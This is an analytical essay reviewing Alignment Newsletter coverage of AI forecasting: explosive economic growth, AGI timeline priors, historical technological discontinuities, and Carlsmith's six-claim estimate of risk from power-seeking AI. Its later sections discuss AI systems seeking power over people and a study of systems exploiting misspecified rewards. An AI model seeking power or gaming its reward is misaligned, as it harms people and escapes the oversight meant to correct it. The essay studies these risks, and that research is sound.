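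The ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question, so Davidson looked for other evidence. The economist Michael Kremer had compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as expected if more people produce more ideas. A perfect match among five regions would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking. Roodman's own test also favours a step, since his model could not account for the speed of the industrial revolution. Davidson concluded that the feedback between people and ideas probably mattered a great deal but was not the only factor.

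Shah's conclusion still holds after both criticisms, though with less support than he had in 2020. Roodman's simulations had made explosive growth vivid to him, but they depend on the smooth acceleration that Garfinkel disputes. The remaining support is a weaker point from Davidson, that growth has sped up before and anyone who rules out another increase has to explain why it can't happen again. Any stronger argument has to be based on what AI would do.

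### Three stories about the next century

Davidson set out three ways of thinking about growth to 2100. In the *ignorance story*, nobody understands growth well enough to trust a model. The growth rate has risen enormously over history, so another tenfold rise is possible. In the *standard story*, growth in the leading economies stays near its rate of the past 150 years, or slows. In the *explosive story*, feedback between output and inputs pushes GWP growth above 30% a year, so the economy doubles in less than three years.

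Economists overwhelmingly favoured the standard story. In the most recent long-range survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson discounted the survey somewhat because the participants rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the organisers had shown them twentieth-century growth figures but nothing about the longer acceleration or about AI.

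He then asked whether theory gives any reason to expect steady growth to last. Most of the models that forecasters use for 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate. When economists try to explain that rate, they usually find that growth stays steady only if some number in the model takes one exact value. A slight change makes growth accelerate without limit or fade away. Davidson gave about 75% probability to an explanation in which ideas get harder to find but a growing population supplies ever more researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so under this explanation, incomes should grow more slowly too.

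AI could change that by replacing the missing people. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because fewer workers are free to use it. In a textbook economy where machines account for 30% of production and workers for 70%, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23%. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output. If technology also improves, output more than doubles, which pays for still more machines and research and restarts the old loop with AI systems in place of children.

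Davidson found that most growth models, including ones economists had built to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth once he added this assumption. He judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain" and thought stagnation was plausible too.

Shah wrote both the summary and the opinion in issue 154, *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI* (2021). His summary is mostly faithful, and it concludes that explosive growth is probable *if* AI can replace arbitrary human workers. It leaves out the survey of economists, which was the strongest evidence that specialists disagreed. Shah also mistakenly wrote that the change in family size after 1880 prevented the population from growing. World population growth sped up until 1968, and Davidson claimed only that extra output had stopped causing extra people in the richest countries. Shah had warned readers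 that he was not an economist, that an error was more likely than usual, and that he normally avoided economics papers for this reason.

### Bottlenecks

Shah reported three objections that Davidson found partly convincing. The first is that no trend towards explosive growth is visible yet, which is evidence against explosive growth in the next couple of decades but much weaker evidence against it by 2100. The second is that growth may depend on a few essential tasks that AI can't do. The third is that there may be physical limits, such as the time it takes to run experiments, move raw materials or get people to adopt new technology.

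The objection about essential tasks is easy to overstate, because a bottleneck puts a ceiling on the size of the economy, and growth could still be explosive for some time before reaching it. Suppose people spend a tenth of their working hours on tasks that no machine can do, and machines take over everything else at no cost. Even in the harshest case, where more of everything else cannot make up for a shortage of those tasks, output rises tenfold once everyone moves over to them. At 30% growth a year, that takes almost nine years. If those tasks take up only a hundredth of working time, the ceiling is a hundredfold rise, which takes more than 17 years at the same rate. Physical limits seem the more serious problem, because they also slow growth before it reaches the ceiling.

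Davidson was not persuaded by the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, because the models that predict explosive growth already include this effect. In these models, the number of AI researchers grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

### Automation and agents

Shah was most interested in how economists picture AI. People who work on alignment often imagine a superintelligent agent, a single system that pursues a goal across many situations, while in growth models AI is a means of automation that takes over tasks one after another. Shah identified the critical assumption as AI being able to do almost every task that a human worker can. The feedback loop doesn't work without this assumption. He regarded the loop as the economic version of recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could repeatedly make itself more capable.

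Shah preferred the automation picture for predicting how AI will enter the economy, and the agent picture for explaining how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong aims. He understood many of his disagreements with Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many separate services rather than a unified agent, in the same terms. He thought some newer accounts of AI catastrophe combined the two pictures by describing a system that goes wrong because it is an agent but spreads through the economy by automating tasks.

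The distinction is helpful, but it gets harder to maintain as automation nears completion, because some of the last tasks to be automated would be ones like running a company or directing a research programme, which involve pursuing goals over years and working around obstacles. An AI system that can do these tasks is much like the agent that alignment researchers worry about. So the assumption that leads to explosive growth also implies the existence of systems that Shah thought could be misaligned.

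He took economic models that divide the economy into many tasks as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that people will build different AI systems for different jobs, in which case teaching AI "humanity's true values" would not be very useful. Since then, developers have mostly built general AI models instead. The leading companies sell models that write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so the values in a single model affect many tasks.

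### A forecast that ignores AI progress

Issue 154 also refers readers to issue 145, which Shah published on 7 April 2021, for earlier evidence that explosive growth is possible. Issue 145 probably covered another of Davidson's forecasts, Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*. Davidson had posted that report twelve days before issue 145 came out, and Shah later listed the issue among his summaries of Open Philanthropy's work.

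In this report Davidson estimated when AGI would arrive without considering how good AI systems were. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. As Epoch AI explains the method, each calendar year counts as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first attempt, f, and lowers the estimate as failures accumulate. In the simplest version, after n failed years,

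chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n).

Laplace's rule for estimating an unknown chance sets f, the chance of success on the first attempt, at one half. Davidson thought this far too high for AGI, since the rule gives the same figure whether an attempt lasts a day or thirty years. He favoured values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. AI research began in 1956, so counting each year as one attempt, there had been about 65 failures by the end of 2020. With f at 1 in 100, the chance of AGI is 1 in 165 in 2021 and about 9% by 2036. With f at 1 in 1,000, the chance by 2036 is 1.5%.

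Davidson also counted extra attempts for years when the number of researchers and the amount of computation grew unusually fast. His final estimates were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

A commenter defended Laplace's rule, and Davidson replied with an example in which someone in 1956 puts 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that 65 years of failure would raise the probability of "impossible" to 92%, leaving a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Replacing Laplace's rule with f at 1 in 100 gives 6.3%, so the more optimistic starting point produces the lower forecast. Davidson also admitted that he might have picked low values of f partly because he knew AGI had not arrived, which would count the same failures twice.

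In a later review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI's team rated Davidson's model the best of those that rely on historical comparisons, and noted that such models gave later dates than models like Cotra's. The gap is large, as Cotra gave an almost 80% chance of an affordable training run by 2100. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI can do, rather than as an overall forecast. By 2026 there is so much evidence of what AI can do that the starting point has little effect on a forecast.

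### Why 2% growth can't last

Shah returned to economic growth in issue 166 of the Alignment Newsletter, which covered Karnofsky's "most important century" series. Karnofsky argued that a business-as-usual future is stranger than it looks. Shah reported that if the economy grew at 2% a year for 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the universe. Growth at that rate can therefore last at most 82 centuries, which makes it less extraordinary to claim that this century is the most important.

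The arithmetic is slightly off. Growing at 2% for 8,200 years multiplies output by about 3 × 10⁷⁰, and Roodman puts the number of atoms in the universe at perhaps 10⁸⁶. Output would take about 10,000 years to reach the equivalent of one of today's economies per atom, so the error hardly affects the argument.

Shah called this "quite a strong argument for the importance of this century", and said it made him more comfortable with grand claims about AGI. It is a good reply to anyone who assumes that steady growth is normal, but it is also consistent with growth continuing for thousands of years and with growth ending in a slowdown. The case for explosive growth before 2100 still depends on Davidson's assumption that AI can do nearly all the work that people do.

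## Abrupt progress in history and the argument for AI catastrophe

People could have years of warning even during explosive economic growth, if the AI systems driving it improved gradually. A single jump from modest to superhuman ability would leave them far less time to notice and correct misbehaving systems. Grace's history of technological jumps is therefore relevant to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

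### Counting progress in years

AI Impacts chose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the data up to some date. It then calculated how many years ahead of that trend the next advance came. *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a jump worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress as a moderate discontinuity, and one worth at least 100 years as a large one. Grace called a discontinuity robust if she judged it clearly outside any plausible extrapolation of the earlier trend.

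Early aircraft show how the count works. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for ocean liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, so aircraft didn't affect the record for Atlantic crossings until 1919, when Alcock and Brown flew across non-stop in about 16 hours, at around four times the average speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had improved steadily over those sixteen years, but the crossing record jumped at once by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

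The choice of curve can greatly change how early a development appears. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's ships of the line. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, following the same kind of curve that Roodman fitted to world output. Their curve reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. Grace reported both results and still listed the ship among the robust cases, so the label depends heavily on her judgement.

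The choice of measure matters too. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also from 1858, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took over a week. At that speed, 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days, so a ship would have been faster for longer messages. AI Impacts measured the time to send 140 characters, so the cable counts as an enormous jump. On that measure, AI Impacts found at least three jumps before 1929 that were each equal to more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, including one of 1,465 years.

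### Ten jumps worth more than a century

Grace's update covered 37 trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working Atlantic cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events produced jumps equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Another 48 departed from the fitted curve by at least ten years of progress, but the earlier trends were too unclear for Grace to give them much weight.

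About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That figure is too high for technology in general because it comes from trends that AI Impacts thought might contain jumps, and AI Impacts offers it only as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a quicker check of 50 technologies, which found a "big" discontinuity in 12 (24%). If only a third of those were large and robust by the stricter test, the share would fall to 8%.

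The upper bound depends on the question. A trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or 3% over thirty years, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. For someone worried that a jump will carry AI across a particular threshold, such as being able to overpower people, 14% is the better starting point.

Measuring jumps in calendar years is also a problem for AI, as a commenter on Grace's report pointed out. When a technology improves by 0.4% a year, a fivefold advance equals 400 years of progress. The efficiency of AI training now triples every year, so a moderate discontinuity, which requires ten years of progress at once, would need a single advance that made training about 59,000 times more efficient. An overnight hundredfold gain would be alarming, yet it would count as only about four years of progress. AI Impacts looked at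 two AI trends and found no substantial jump in either. AlexNet, an important image-labelling neural network, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years early in 2008 stands out. These findings are weak reassurance because AI can change so much in four years.

The investigation is more useful for what it suggests about where jumps happen. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. Explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and then the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. But Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. If progress is smoother in whatever people are paying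 for, AI progress is more likely to be gradual, because companies are spending heavily to make AI useful.

Thresholds, by contrast, make abrupt progress in AI more plausible. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it has to travel at thousands of knots, far faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets could therefore improve steadily for years and still produce a jump in the speed of ocean crossings when they first had the range. Similarly, an AI system that makes one serious mistake a week may be of little use for running a year-long research project, but a modest gain in reliability could make it very useful. Grace noted that an observer who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. She also found that 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that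 pattern is real, a jump in AI might be followed by faster progress, leaving even less time to react.

### What Shah thought about jumps

Shah's view of discontinuities is clear from issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, published before Grace's update, though it is unconfirmed whether he assessed Grace's report in issue 97, *Are there historical examples of large, robust discontinuities?* In issue 80, he summarised AI Impacts' conversations with four researchers, including himself. All four thought people would probably solve AI safety without extra effort from those focused on the long-term future. He wrote that they were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and found discontinuities "relatively unlikely". Such optimists expected AI to develop gradually and people to fix problems as they came up. In the comments under issue 118, Shah's case for optimism again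 depended on there being no huge discontinuity.

Shah therefore held this view before he could have seen Grace's results, which count slightly against it. AI Impacts had earlier judged the arguments for a jump at AGI "uncompelling, but not decisively so", and thought large jumps were rare in technology generally, having verified only about five. After finding many more, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

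The progress of AI itself is a better argument for Shah's view. Someone who expects a jump like the one in 1945 has to think that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do, as nuclear fission differs from burning a chemical. AI abilities have improved fairly smoothly with computing power since 2020, which gives little support for that idea.

Smooth progress can still be very fast. People on both sides of this debate mostly agree that progress will be extremely rapid once AI reaches human level, but disagree about how much AI will have changed before then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in the filing for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Shah's gradual path should produce warnings like this one, but "imminently"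 leaves little time to act on it.

### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning their model includes what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith worries about power-seeking misalignment, in which problems with a system's objectives lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

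He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. Each claim's probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the claims are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
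| 3. Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate would be a couple of percentage points higher, because a catastrophe could also happen if one of these assumptions were false.

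Claims 3 to 5 depend on whether possible remedies fail, and Carlsmith thought each would be hard to carry out. Nobody knows how to give a system exactly the right objectives. Developers could build narrow systems, or ones with only short-term goals, but more general systems with longer-term goals would be more useful. A strict safety test before deployment would not stop a system from seeking power during training, and competition would push companies to deploy early. Correcting a system after deployment requires people to remain at least as powerful as the system.

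### Shah's rerun

Shah wrote both the summary and the opinion on Carlsmith's report in issue 170 of the Alignment Newsletter (2021). He called it "a great investigation" of the usual argument for existential risk from AI systems that work against people. Before seeing Carlsmith's probabilities, he entered his own, which gave an overall risk of 3%. He then decided that his probability for claim 4 was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. If he changed nothing else, he raised his probability for that claim by about a third.

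Shah attributed most of the remaining gap to his greater optimism about remedies, and called the differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The arithmetic supports this, since lowering either of Carlsmith's two 40% figures to 31% would also bring the total down to 4%, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to within nine points.

Shah did his rerun without seeing Carlsmith's numbers, so it is a useful check on Carlsmith's individual judgements. But it doesn't test the division into six claims, because any tendency of that division to push the answer too low would affect both of their estimates.

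### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on AI risk, argued in his comments on Carlsmith's report that breaking the argument into six claims will typically lead people to assign too low a probability to the whole argument. Shah summarised these comments in the same issue.

Small errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities raises the final estimate from 5% to 12%. The probabilities are also likely to be too low, because people find it hard to assume fully that the earlier claims are true. By claim 5, for instance, companies have deployed systems they failed to align, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who still pictures today's fairly competent institutions will be too optimistic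 about what happens next.

But a single overall guess has its own bias, since a vivid and coherent story can seem more likely than the probabilities of its parts imply. Splitting the argument also shows where two people disagree, which comparing their overall guesses can't do. A fairer test would also split the case for safety into everything that has to go right, then check whether the two resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

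Shah gave no opinion on Soares's objection. Carlsmith's estimate later moved in Soares's direction, and by May 2022 he put the risk above 10%. Shah's 4% was close to a figure that Carlsmith abandoned within six months. The increase doesn't show that the method was biased, because a change of mind about one or two claims could have had the same effect.

### Warnings and the time to use them

Soares also disagreed with Carlsmith about warning shots. He did not expect misaligned AI to cause trillions of dollars of damage without also causing an existential catastrophe, because he thought AI would pass too quickly through the range of ability where it could do only the former. This disagreement is about abruptness, because Carlsmith's 40% for claim 5 implies a 60% chance that people recover after claim 4 comes true, and they can recover only if the systems that do the damage are still weak enough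 to stop.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that people would have many opportunities to influence the outcome on a gradual path, though no one would be in full control. Carlsmith's table gives a rough idea of how much worse an abrupt path could be. Suppose his figures describe a gradual path, and that a jump would raise the probability of claim 5 to 100%, because recovery would be impossible, and of claim 3 to 80%, because developers could not learn from weaker systems first. The total risk would then be about 26%. If the chance of such a jump is 14%, which is the share of progress in Grace's trends that came from large jumps, the overall risk rises from 5% to about 8%. The inputs are guesses, but the three-point increase is larger than the gap between Shah's and Carlsmith's estimates. Shah's confidence that progress will be gradual may therefore matter more to his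 low estimate than his optimism about any particular remedy.

A gradual path helps only if people respond to the warnings. Soares expected them to keep deploying risky systems anyway, and pointed out that COVID-19 had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The comparison has some merit, but a company whose own product causes enormous damage has a more direct reason to change its behavior than a government has after a pandemic of disputed origin.

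Warning signs may also appear late even when capability grows smoothly. Issue 170 covered *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a paper then under anonymous review, about systems that exploit the difference between the reward they are trained on and what their designers want. The researchers tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments and made the systems more capable in several ways, such as enlarging their neural networks. They saw exploitation in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it rose sharply after a moderate increase in capability. Zach, the contributor who summarised the paper, found the results less surprising because the rewards were obviously wrong. Shah added that one of the rewards, average speed in a driving simulation, was the default, and that the researchers noticed the problem only after training large networks on it.
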